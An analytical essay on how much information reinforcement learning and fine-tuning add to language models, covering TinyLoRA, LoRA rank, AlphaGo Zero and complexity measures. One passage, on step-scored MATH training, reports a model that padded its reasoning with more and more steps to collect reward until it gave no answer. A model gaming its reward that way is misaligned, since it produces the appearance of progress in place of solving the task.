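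This reading has two problems. First, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge, the developers of both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in their post-training mix, and a model already trained on a task needs little further instruction in it. Second, no program they tried, of any length, closed the gap between the SmolLM3 base model's 58.4% and the released model's 82.8%. The experiment therefore shows that a respectable score is a short description away from the base model, but it doesn't show this for the released model. Some of the gap may also come from mid-training, in which SmolLM3 was trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens after the checkpoint that served as the base.

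The same curves provided a reply to Chen and colleagues. Training only the output layer of Olmo3-7B gave programs that were neither short nor accurate, so it is a poor way to look for small changes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason why a superficial change must be a linear change at the last layer. They also tried to shorten their programs by storing a few batches of training data with multipliers that set the strength of each batch's update, but this didn't help. Either the curves are already close to the true minimum or the combination was a bad one, and they don't claim to know which.

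### How small a weight update can be

Researchers were shrinking weight updates for years before anyone measured whole programs. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, picked random directions in the space of all the weights and trained only how far to move along each one. With 200 trainable numbers, RoBERTa, an early language model, reached 90% of full fine-tuning's performance on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers.

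BitDelta, a method Liu and colleagues published in 2024, compresses the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per weight with little loss of performance. For SmolLM3 that would be 3 billion bits, about a hundred times the size of the compressed GSM8K training data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this comparison to argue that one bit per weight is a poor estimate of what fine-tuning adds. The same change can have descriptions of very different lengths, and only the length of the shortest measures its information.

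Reinforcement learning should need especially small updates if its rewards carry so few bits. Thinking Machines tested this by comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. To make the comparison fair, it searched for the best learning rate in every condition.

In supervised fine-tuning, high-rank LoRA learned at the same pace as full fine-tuning. Lower ranks followed the same curve at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on the rank, probably because the dataset contained more information than the adapters could hold. They kept learning after that, though less efficiently, and their loss did not level off at a fixed floor.

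LoRA rank made little difference in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and MATH. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data are known to improve its maths, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. Within the noise, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak performance as full fine-tuning. They found the same with a Qwen3 base model on DeepMath, a larger and harder collection, and on held-out AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Under both methods the model began to backtrack and check its own work, and its reasoning grew longer.

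In synthetic experiments, networks can store 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 3 million parameters of the rank-1 Llama add-on could store 6 million bits, nearly 20 times what the rewards of the MATH run could carry, so the experiment fits the argument from rewards well. Storage is not the only thing that matters, though, since an add-on confined to the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, did worse than one of almost equal size in its other main layers.

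Rank 1 may not match full fine-tuning on every task. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, the blogger kalomaze trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning at ranks 1, 4, 16 and 64. Rank 1 was enough for the model to learn to keep an alphabetical list of names up to date over several turns, though full fine-tuning was slightly better. On a task that involved putting the shuffled steps of a procedure back in order, ranks 1 and 4 were well behind after 100 training steps. The differences between ranks were wider still on long maths problems with another model.

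kalomaze suspects that the small add-ons only learn more slowly, since their scores were still rising when the runs ended. That seems likely, because rewards over 100 steps should carry far less than even a rank-1 add-on can hold. But then storage capacity alone doesn't predict how well a small update will do within a given budget of training.

### Thirteen numbers

Rank-1 LoRA still trains millions of numbers because every matrix in the model gets its own add-on, whose size depends on the matrix's width. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method that removes this dependence.

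It starts from the singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix W as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern detects one direction in the input and writes one direction to the output, with a certain strength. Keeping only the r strongest patterns gives W ≈ UΣVᵀ, where V holds the input directions, Σ the strengths and U the output directions. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, freezes all three and trains a small r × r matrix R between them:

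W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

At r = 2 this takes four numbers per matrix, whatever the size of W. R determines how the matrix recombines patterns that it already uses. TinyLoRA goes further and builds R from fixed random matrices P₁ to P_u, so that only their multipliers need training:

R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u

Finally, many matrices in the model share the same multipliers. If all of them do, the whole update is u numbers, and u can be 1. Each trained number shifts many matrices at once, in random directions chosen beforehand.

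Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 GSM8K training problems by adjusting 13 such numbers. This model had already been instruction-tuned, so it was not strictly a base model. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes, not counting the rest of the recipe, which a later section considers. The run made three passes through the problems with four attempts at each problem per pass, or about 90,000 episodes, so its rewards could have carried up to about 90,000 bits. But with the starting model and the random matrices fixed, the tuned model can hold at most 208 bits of information about the scorer, because that is the size of its update.

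Training 13 numbers raised the model's GSM8K score by 15 points according to the paper's text, but by 3.6 according to its results table. In the text, the untrained model scores 76%, and training raises it to 91% with 13 numbers and to 95% with 120. In the table, the untrained 7B model scores 88.2%, and 91.8% after training 13 numbers on a different set of maths problems. The table lists 76.0% as the score of the smaller 3B model, so the figure in the text may be a slip. The two baselines may instead come from different prompts and scoring, which is quite possible because Morris and colleagues took the table's scores for untrained and fully fine-tuned models from another group's study. They don't reconcile the two figures.

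The table gives a better picture on harder tests. For these runs the training set was about 8,500 difficult maths problems.

| Test | No training | 13 numbers | 196 numbers | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
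| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

On average, 13 numbers recover 9.8 of the 14.9 points that full fine-tuning adds, about two thirds, and 196 numbers recover 87%. The share varies widely between tests. On Minerva Math, 13 numbers recover 1.4 of a possible 12.9 points. The share is also smaller for the 3B model, where 16 numbers recover less than a third of the average gain. Morris and colleagues found that larger models need smaller updates, consistent with Aghajanyan and colleagues' result.

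Supervised fine-tuning did much worse at this size. On GSM8K it reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, which is 8 and 11 points below reinforcement learning. These gaps don't depend on the disputed baseline, but if the untrained model really scored 88.2% under the same conditions, supervised training made it worse.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what each method requires the update to store. Supervised training pushes a model to predict every token of a demonstration, including accidents of wording unrelated to solving the problem. In reinforcement learning the model writes the text itself, and only features that correlate with success are consistently reinforced, while the rest average out over many attempts. This is a hypothesis, and the experiment can't distinguish it from the simpler explanation that imitating the demonstrations, which were in somebody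 else's style, may take more parameters than adjusting the model's own style.

### What the thirteen numbers might be doing

Morris and colleagues offer a theory close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. The knowledge needed for GSM8K may already be in the weights, so that only the style has to change. For example, a model may need very few trained parameters to learn to write longer answers, which is known to help with maths.

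Morris and colleagues' results with other models give the theory some support. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers and needed about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. They generally needed around ten times as many as Qwen models for the same performance. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, the update is small because Qwen had already learned to solve such problems, as the hypothesis predicts. But the 26-byte figure would then be specific to Qwen and school maths, and a poor guide to other models and subjects. All their experiments were on maths.

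Later work shows that with so few numbers to set, a developer doesn't need gradients. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) set the numbers in a TinyLoRA add-on, counted how many training problems the model then solved, and used a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next setting. They compared this method with reinforcement learning on ten models from four families, allowing both about the same number of attempts. On the models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the gradient-free method passed reinforcement learning's final score after about 2,000 attempts on average, while reinforcement learning had used 101,000.

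Two thousand verdicts carry at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it scores answers in which the model always picks its most probable token. Kulkarni and colleagues could train for that directly, whereas reinforcement learning has to train on randomly sampled answers. The comparison is also between two ways of setting the same few parameters, so it shows how little it takes to find a good setting, but not how much a good setting improves each model.

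A single tiny add-on seems to be limited in how much it can improve a model. *BoostLoRA* (2026) puts the limit for Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K at 87.2%, which TinyLoRA reaches with 8,064 parameters. Training several tiny add-ons in turn, each on the problems the model still got wrong, raised the score to 89.1%, above both that limit and the 87.0% from full fine-tuning.

### Why a short update cannot memorise

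A short description also guarantees something about the tuned model. Suppose training uses N problems, drawn at random, and the update is b bits long. For any one update chosen in advance, the probability that its pass rate on those N problems exceeds its true pass rate by more than ε is at most e^(−2Nε²), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. There are only 2ᵇ possible updates, so the probability that even one of them is so misleading is at most 2ᵇ × e^(−2Nε²). Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

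ε = √((b ln 2 + ln 20) / 2N)

With b = 208 and N = 7,500, ε is about 0.10. So with 95% confidence, a model with a 26-byte update scores at most 10 points lower on new problems of the same kind than on the ones it trained on. The guarantee covers every possible 26-byte update at once, so it holds however many of them were tried during training. The formula gives no useful guarantee for a rank-1 LoRA with 3 million 16-bit numbers, because ε is then about 47 and the gap can't be larger than 1.

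Researchers call such a bound vacuous. Aghajanyan and colleagues had already linked their low-dimensional updates to guarantees that don't depend on the size of the model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA for the same purpose, because even ordinary LoRA updates are too large to give useful bounds.

The guarantee supports part of the case for short descriptions. Thirteen numbers can't store the answers to thousands of problems, so the change they make must be general. But the calculation assumes that the starting model was fixed before the problems were drawn. If some of the GSM8K training problems were in Qwen's pretraining data, the model could reproduce answers that the update never had to store, and its training score could be far above its score on new problems.

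## The case that a few bits can still amount to learning

The previous section's argument was that if the tuned model has a short description, the base model already contained nearly everything. The board game Go is a counterexample to that kind of reasoning.

### Perfect play from a page of rules

The rules of Go fit on a page, and a short program can work out perfect play from them alone. It tries every legal move, every reply to each of them, and so on to the end of every possible game, where the rules settle who has won. Then it works backwards from the final positions, assuming that each player always chooses the move with the best outcome for them. The code would take perhaps a hundred lines, so given the rules, perfect play has a description of a few kilobytes at most.

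A skill can have a short description relative to some starting point even if the starting point doesn't already contain the skill. The rules of Go determine perfect play, so perfect play has a short description relative to the rules. Yet people who have only read the rules play badly, and programmers who knew them could not hand-code a strong player. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn the game from records of human play or by playing against themselves.

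The short program is useless because it would take too long to run. Suppose the rules end every game after 700 moves. Each turn offers up to 362 choices (361 points and a pass), so there are up to 362⁷⁰⁰ possible games, or about 10¹⁷⁹¹, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no time limit in their definition of task complexity, so perfect Go counts as a simple task even without a model. A program of a few kilobytes can play it by exhaustive search. They measure how much information a model contains about a task by how much access to the model shortens the program, which for Go is at most a few kilobytes. By that measure, even the strongest Go network contains almost no information about Go. Finding formal proofs has the same problem, since a short program can list all possible proofs in order of length and check each one. The three tasks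 in their experiments are less affected, because no amount of computation can derive English or French vocabulary from scratch.

### What AlphaGo Zero got from the rules

DeepMind's Go programs make a good test case because their developers recorded what they were trained on. The early versions of AlphaGo learned first from the moves of human experts, and one of them beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* then described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and was given only the rules. After playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

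Each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games ended in a win or a loss, so the results carried at most 4.9 million bits, or about 610 kilobytes. The ceiling for DeepSeek-R1-Zero is slightly higher, at 5.3 million bits. But even 4.9 million is too high for an observer with unlimited computing power, because AlphaGo Zero had the rules, and the rules determine who has won. Training used random numbers, but a computer can generate these from a short seed. The rules, the training code and the seed would then determine every game and the final weights.

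*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero as an example. The rules of its games and its algorithm are both simple to describe, but training leaves megabytes of information in the weights and produces superhuman play. Shannon's and Kolmogorov's theories both seem to imply that little or no learning took place, a conclusion the paper describes as "clearly missing the mark".

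Most of what AlphaGo Zero learned came from a richer signal than game results. Its network reads a position and produces a probability for each of the 362 moves, along with an estimate v of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play, favouring moves that have led to good positions, that the network rates highly, or that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program adds the estimate to the running averages of the moves that led there. The program then calculates the share π of simulations that began with each available move. Choosing moves by these shares usually gives stronger play than choosing by the network's own probabilities.

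Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game, +1 or −1, and pₐ is the probability that the network gave to move a. The first term teaches the network to predict the winner. The second has the same form as the pretraining loss, with the search's preferences in place of the next token. If the network gave a move 5% and the search spent 1,000 of its 1,600 simulations on it, training pushes the 5% towards 62.5%. The network therefore learns by imitating a stronger player, which is the same network with time to look ahead.

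Naming one move out of 362 takes up to 8.5 bits, so a game of 200 moves gives up to 1,700 bits for the moves and one for the result. Over 4.9 million such games, the total is 8.3 billion bits, or about a gigabyte. This figure is rough. The network soon learns to predict much of what the search will prefer, which lowers the figure, but the shares contain more information than the name of one move, which raises it.

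The program computed this entire gigabyte from the rules, with no outside data. At 200 moves a game, the run needed about 1.6 trillion simulations. Each search took about 0.4 seconds, so the program did around 12 years of searching in three days by playing many games at once.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to three games. In training, it played 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and 21 million of Go, with 800 simulations per move. The developers used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and only 64 to train the networks on them. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish, a champion chess program, although it examined about 80,000 positions per second compared with Stockfish's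 70 million.

Several results suggest that AlphaGo Zero learned Go in the ordinary sense. After three hours of training it grabbed stones greedily, as human beginners do, and after 19 hours it had learned basic strategy. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals study and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human experts' moves. That network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

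The weights kept much of what the search had found. Silver and colleagues trained a larger version for 40 days and 29 million games, then tested its network without search by playing the move it rated most likely. It scored 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui scored 3,144 using search on 176 graphics processors. Search during play still mattered a great deal. With it, the new program scored 5,185, and by the usual formula the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the program with search.

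AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that a system can learn a great deal from little outside information, but weak evidence that one pass-or-fail result per episode is enough, because its search also produced a detailed training target for every move. The policy-gradient methods that developers use on language models instead apply the same multiplier to every token of an attempt. Self-play also kept the two sides evenly matched, so neither went through a long series of failures, in which each result carries almost no information.

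### Why a maths answer can carry no information

A maths problem's wording determines its answer, so H(answer | question) = 0 for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. But someone who has to guess the number of primes below one million, and considers 20,000 numbers equally likely, gains about 14 bits from learning that the answer is 78,498.

The ceiling of 320,000 reward bits for the run on MATH also falls to zero for the unlimited reasoner. If Shannon information from outside limited how much mathematics a model could learn, a model could learn nothing from such a run or from a mathematics textbook.

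The counting argument still holds, but it limits only how many different models the verdicts can lead to, not how much computation went into making each one. A language model may write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps on one problem. When those steps reach the right answer, training makes similar steps more likely next time. As in AlphaGo Zero, the weights store the results of the model's own work, although a single verdict gives much less guidance about which steps to keep. A later section covers how much a model can gain by repeating this.

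### Measures that count computation

The simplest way to repair Kolmogorov's definition is to add a time limit. The time-bounded complexity Kᵗ(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x from y within t steps. With a limit of a minute per move, the exhaustive Go program no longer qualifies, and neither does a program that repeats AlphaGo Zero's training before its first move. The shortest known program that plays as well as AlphaGo Zero in that time probably includes a large trained network.

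Leonid Levin's version replaces the limit with a price:

Kt(x) = min { length of P + log₂ t }

where P is a program that prints x in t steps. Each doubling of the running time costs one bit. The 10¹⁷⁹¹ games of the exhaustive Go program therefore add only about 5,950 bits, less than a kilobyte, so perfect Go still looks simple. The total makes more sense as an exponent. If a computer can check answers, it can run all possible programs side by side, giving the shorter ones more time, and it will find x in roughly 2 to the power Kt(x) steps. For Go that is more than 2⁵⁹⁵⁰ steps, which is hopeless.

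Limiting a program's running time doesn't account for how hard the program is to find. Cryptographers use generators that stretch a short secret seed into a long string, and they believe that no feasible test can tell the string from coin flips. Finzi and colleagues point out that such a string has low time-bounded complexity and low Levin complexity, because the generator and the seed reproduce it quickly, even though it looks like noise to anyone without the seed.

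In 1988 Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, the number of steps a nearly shortest program needs to produce an object. A million zeros are shallow, and so are a million coin flips, since the shortest program for the flips just prints them. AlphaGo Zero's weights are probably deep, because the only known short program that produces them runs trillions of simulations. Depth can miss the work that went into a very short object. Any program that could repeat the training behind the 13-number update in the previous section would be far longer than the update's 26 bytes, so the shortest program for the update presumably just prints the numbers, which makes the update shallow.

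The usable information of Xu and colleagues, introduced in the first section, depends on what a limited family of predictors can do. Under this definition, a maths answer sensibly carries information for a predictor that can't work it out. Finzi and colleagues object that the definition limits how long a predictor takes to run, but not how long it takes to find a good one. If the family contains every setting of a Go network's weights, the definition assumes that the best setting is already available, although training may never reach it.

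Finzi and colleagues' own measure, epiplexity (short for epistemic complexity), is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Take all programs P that assign probabilities to the data X and finish within T steps, and find the one that minimises

length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

Epiplexity is the first term, the length of the best program. The second term is the number of bits needed to write out the data given the program's predictions, and it measures what remains random to this learner. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity because nothing in them is worth learning, and the pattern 010101 has almost none because a tiny program captures it.

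Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on elementary cellular automata. Such an automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets every cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so naming one takes 8 bits. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models learned the pattern almost at once under rule 15 and made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling as computation increased, and the measured epiplexity was high. The first row and the rule determine the last row, so the last row has zero Shannon information given both. The three rules take the same number of bits to describe, but they differ greatly in how much there is to learn.

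In another experiment with rule 54, one model predicted the final row directly and another wrote out the intermediate rows first. With little computation, the direct model did better, probably by learning how recurring patterns travel and collide. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because that model had learned the simple rule. A learner without enough computation to run the short program has to store more information. The same trade-off exists in Go, where an exhaustive search program would be short but impossibly slow, while AlphaGo Zero is large and fast.

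The order of the same data can change what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of human chess games, with either the moves or the final board first. Both orders contain the same total Shannon information, but the models that saw the board first had a harder prediction task and higher epiplexity. With some further training, they did as well as the others on chess puzzles and much better at judging which side was ahead.

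Epiplexity is hard to measure. Finzi and colleagues estimate it by training neural networks, and the simpler of their two methods typically gives values several times higher than the more rigorous one. They also stress that a high value doesn't guarantee that what a model has learned will help with any particular task. But their estimates count the computation used for training as well as for prediction, which the older definitions leave out.

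### Why a tiny update is different from the rules of Go

Someone who thinks post-training mostly elicits abilities can accept all of this and still have a good reply. The exhaustive Go program can be short because its running time is unlimited. The 26-byte update of Morris and colleagues adds no running time per token, because it changes only the values in the model's existing matrices and the computer then does the same multiplications as before. The update is also too small to contain a method for solving maths problems. If the tuned model solves more of them in the same time, the computation that solves them must come almost entirely from the starting model.

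AlphaGo Zero started from random weights that held no such machinery, so training had to build it. As far as anyone knows, the result takes megabytes to store if it has to play quickly. It also has a short description, but recovering the network from it requires repeating the whole training run.

The reply does depend on how long the tuned model's answers are. The time per token stays the same, but a model that writes three times as many tokens uses three times as much computation on each problem. Thinking Machines saw reasoning grow longer during reinforcement learning, and Morris and colleagues suggest that longer answers may explain part of their gains. A fair test would give the starting model as many tokens per problem as the tuned one uses. But the extra computation is far less than the exhaustive Go program needs, and a model that does better with more tokens must already be able to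 use them.

The reply also covers only some of the short descriptions in the previous section. It works for the programs of about 500 bytes that consist mostly of a prompt, since reading a prompt takes little time. It doesn't work for the 40-kilobyte description of the model trained on MATH, because that description rebuilds the weights by repeating all 320,000 attempts. It is short for the same reason AlphaGo Zero's is. The data programs of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, which gave the best results at medium lengths, fall in between. They fine-tune the model before it answers, so their length doesn't include the computation that a training run takes.

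### Run cost and search cost in five cases

The reply depends on how much computation it takes to run an update, which is separate from how much it takes to find one. A short recipe can require a lot of computation for either. Each recipe's length in the table is measured with the starting point already available, whether that is a locked file, a rule book or a model.

| Case | Length of the recipe | Search cost | Run cost |
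|---|---|---|---|
| A file locked with a random 80-bit password | 80 bits | About 6 × 10²³ guesses on average | Very low |
| Perfect Go, by exhaustive search | A few kilobytes | None, since the method is well known | Up to 10¹⁷⁹¹ games |
| Strong Go, by AlphaGo Zero's network | Megabytes of weights | 4.9 million games | At most 1,600 simulations per move |
| The 13-number update | 26 bytes | About 90,000 attempts | Same per token as before |
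| Fine-tuning on 1,000 new phone numbers | About 33,000 bits | None, if the developer supplies them | Same per token as before |

The locked file resembles copy B in the first section, whose knowledge was present but out of reach. A thief trying a billion passwords a second would need about 19 million years on average to guess the right one. The comparison works only if the password is much shorter than the contents. A key as long as the message could turn any file into any text, so it would make no sense to say that the file already contained the text.

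In Go, computation during training and computation during play can replace each other. The exhaustive program needs no training but could never finish a single move. AlphaGo Zero's developers ran a very large amount of search once, during training, and afterwards the network could play a good move after a single evaluation. In effect, the network learned to avoid most of the search. The rules did not contain this skill in any form that a player could use.

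The 13-number update scores low on every measure in the table. Its 208 bits have 2²⁰⁸, or about 4 × 10⁶², possible settings, and gradient-based training found a good one in about 90,000 attempts. The gradient-free method of Kulkarni and colleagues needed only about 2,000 on models of similar size. Many settings must therefore be good, or the good ones must be easy to find from the starting point. By Li and Liu's standard of what a model can reach within a budget, this is about as clear a case of elicitation as there is in the evidence, at least for school maths and a model that may have seen similar problems before.

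The phone numbers also take little compute to add and use, yet adding them is learning, because their 33,000 bits can come only from outside the model. An update of 208 bits can hold only six of the numbers. The compute needed to find or run an update therefore can't settle whether adding the numbers is learning, and counting the bits from outside can't settle that question for Go.

Most reinforcement-learning runs on language models fall between the 13-number update and AlphaGo Zero. For the Llama model that Thinking Machines trained on MATH, the 40-kilobyte recipe is slow because it repeats the training. The rank-1 add-on is a fast recipe and performed as well as full fine-tuning. However, its three million numbers take about 6 megabytes at 16 bits each. If the shortest fast recipe for the same gain is a few bytes long, the base model already had nearly all the skill. If it is close to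 6 megabytes, training may have stored a good deal of new work in the weights, as it did in AlphaGo Zero.

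## Whether one bit per episode counts everything that reaches the weights

The 40 kilobytes attributed to the Llama run on MATH include only the verdicts, not the information in the problems. The run used no tools, written feedback or teacher model, but other runs use some or all of these. An agent that works for an hour in a code repository reads files and error messages before anyone grades the result, and what it reads can also affect the weights.

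### A long gradient and a short message

After Thinking Machines published its one-bit argument in 2025, other researchers responded to it on Twitter. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Aryaman Arora discussed whether an update must carry more than one bit, since the gradient is a long vector that depends on every token of the attempt. Susan Zhang objected that one bit per episode comes from grading only the end result, and that a developer can supply more by scoring steps or single tokens. Rishabh Agarwal argued that a bit confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than one confirming a one-in-ten solution.

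Separating the entropy of the update from its information about the task resolves the puzzle about the long vector. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens with 0.3 bits of entropy per token. Someone who has the weights but not the random seeds would need about 300 bits to identify the attempt, and therefore the direction of the gradient. All 300 bits come from the random number generator. Only the multiplier on the gradient depends on the answer key, so the earlier limit of one bit still holds. Each additional sample adds more of this randomness and one more verdict.

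The one-bit figure holds only while the model's text is independent of the unknown facts about the task. A tool reply partway through an episode breaks that independence, as does any feedback more detailed than pass or fail. Zhang was therefore right that the figure comes from the choice of feedback, not from reinforcement learning itself.

Agarwal was right that a single episode can carry far more than one bit. A success with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, which is about 20 bits at one in a million and 3.3 bits at one in ten. But it takes about a million attempts to get the rarer success, and the million pass/fail results together carry only about 21 bits. The limit of one bit applies to the average episode. Ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't follow Agarwal's advice, though. If the baseline equals the pass rate, the rare success gets a multiplier of 0.999999 and the common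 one gets 0.9, although the rare one carries six times as many bits.

### The limit with the other channels included

Let Qᵢ be the prompt of episode i, Oᵢ everything that tools return during it, and Rᵢ the feedback on it, in whatever form. Let X now stand for everything unknown about the task and its environment. Given the base model, the code and the seeds, the tuned weights W are a function of these inputs, so the data-processing inequality gives

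I(W;X) ≤ Σᵢ [H(Qᵢ) + H(Oᵢ) + H(Rᵢ)]

Each entropy measures the uncertainty left for someone who knows everything earlier in the run, including the model's own text. With known prompts, no tools and pass-or-fail rewards, the entropies add up to at most one bit per episode, as before.

The table gives rough ceilings for one episode in which a coding agent takes 20 steps and writes 10,000 tokens. The quantities are illustrative. New text counts as about 1 bit per token, the rate Thinking Machines gives for typical datasets.

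| Source of information | Assumption | Rough ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail at the end | Half of attempts pass | 1 bit |
| Graded score | 0 to 10 tests passed | 3.5 bits |
| Pass or fail for each step | 20 steps | 20 bits |
| Written critique | 100 tokens | 100 bits |
| Tool output | 20,000 new tokens | 20,000 bits |
| Teacher's score for each token | 8 distinguishable levels | 30,000 bits |

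### Prompts

The table leaves out prompts because they belong to the whole run. If a MATH problem takes about 100 tokens to state, the 10,000 problems in the Llama run contain about a million bits, three times the most its rewards could carry. A person could also pass on information by choosing the order of the problems. Ordering all 10,000 could carry up to 118,000 bits, and sorting them into five levels of difficulty could carry up to 23,000. A random shuffle carries no information about the task. A program that picks the next problem based on the model's recent pass rates adds none, because it only reuses information from the rewards.

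In reinforcement learning the loss covers only what the model wrote, so the model isn't trained to predict the prompt. A prompt affects the weights by changing what the model writes, and only if some attempts at that problem score better than others. In a maths run, an observer with unlimited computing power could work out every answer from the prompts alone, but for a real model the prompts mostly determine what it practises.

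### Tools and environments

Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative cites Steve Newman's complaint that a model trained on month-long projects would learn only one bit from each. But the model would also read a month's worth of replies, files and test results. The same applies to Ord's example, in which o3 had about 16 million tokens per task and wrote perhaps a million of them. Most of the other 15 million are probably the same context, read again at every step. If only 1% were new text from outside, that would still be about 150,000 bits per episode at one bit per token, compared with at most one bit from the verdict.

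Suppose an agent opens a configuration file and finds that a server uses port 48213. There are 65,536 possible port numbers, so the number carries 16 bits. The agent types it into its next command, the task succeeds, and training makes those digits more likely. Developers usually exclude tool output from the loss because the model didn't write it, but the number still enters the weights through the model's command. The reward supplied at most one bit, but it also determined whether the other 16 had any effect. If every attempt had succeeded, or every attempt had failed, the average-reward baseline would have cancelled the update.

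A tool's output adds to the count only if it supplies information in Shannon's sense, as an unfamiliar file or a customer's reply does. A calculator's output follows from its input, so it saves the model computation but adds no information.

Information that arrives during an episode may also never reach the weights. Training might teach the agent to read the port number from the file rather than to memorize it, and reading it is usually the better lesson. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether training with critiques improves a model's first attempts when no critique is available. During training, the model attempted a problem, read a critique and tried again, and ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded both attempts. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, its first attempts then solved 35.2%,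 against 37.3% for a model trained without critiques, and on shortest-path puzzles both scored about 38%. They conclude that this kind of training teaches a model to use feedback but does little for its first attempts. But on a matrix puzzle, training with critiques raised first-attempt accuracy from 12.5% to 95%.

### Graded scores, step scores and the designers' choices

A score with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits. Ord's 32-bit score would carry 32 bits only if all four billion values were about equally likely and the differences between them meant something. If another grader would often move a score out of 100 by five points either way, the scale effectively has about ten levels and carries a little over 3 bits. This supports Ord's doubts about partial credit.

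Scoring every step as pass or fail raises the limit to one bit per step, if the algorithm uses each score separately. If it instead adds 20 of these scores into one number and applies that number to the whole attempt, the sum has only 21 possible values and carries at most 4.4 bits.

Step scores also depend on a scorer, which can be wrong. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a solo project for a Stanford course, trained a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion weights on MATH. In one set of runs, a separate model scored each step for plausibility without seeing the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to a peak of about 48%, then fell to zero in every run. The trained model had learned to write more and more steps, each of which could earn reward, until it reached the length limit without giving an answer. The step scores supplied more bits per episode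 than a final verdict would have, but many of those bits were about what the scorer rated as plausible.

People also pass information to the model when they adjust its training. If a team tries M configurations and keeps the one with the best score, its choice carries at most log₂ M bits, so choosing among a thousand full runs adds at most 10 bits. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each size of update, so each choice carried less than 3 bits. A developer who reads failed attempts and writes a 500-token grading guide might add a few hundred bits.

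Such choices can matter far more than their size in bits suggests. Gernitis had to decide whether a step ends at one line break or two, which is a single bit. Two line breaks gave too few steps, and he suspects that one gave too many and contributed to the collapse. The number of bits also doesn't measure the work of making these choices, since each comparison between configurations takes a whole run.

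### Written feedback

A critique can show where an error is, while a verdict shows only that there is one. Song and colleagues used a 235-billion-weight Qwen3 model to criticise the answers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, and tried two ways of using the critiques to improve the Llama model's first attempts. In self-distillation, the Llama model revises its answer after reading the critique, and is then trained to give the revised answer from the original question alone. In feedback modelling, it also learns to predict the critique, using the ordinary next-token loss.

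| First-attempt accuracy | Before training | Verdicts only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-teller puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH (trained on DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

The gains over verdicts alone are large on the puzzles and modest on maths. Self-distillation did worse when the researchers replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic was about thirty times the size of the learner, so its critiques may also have passed on its own solutions.

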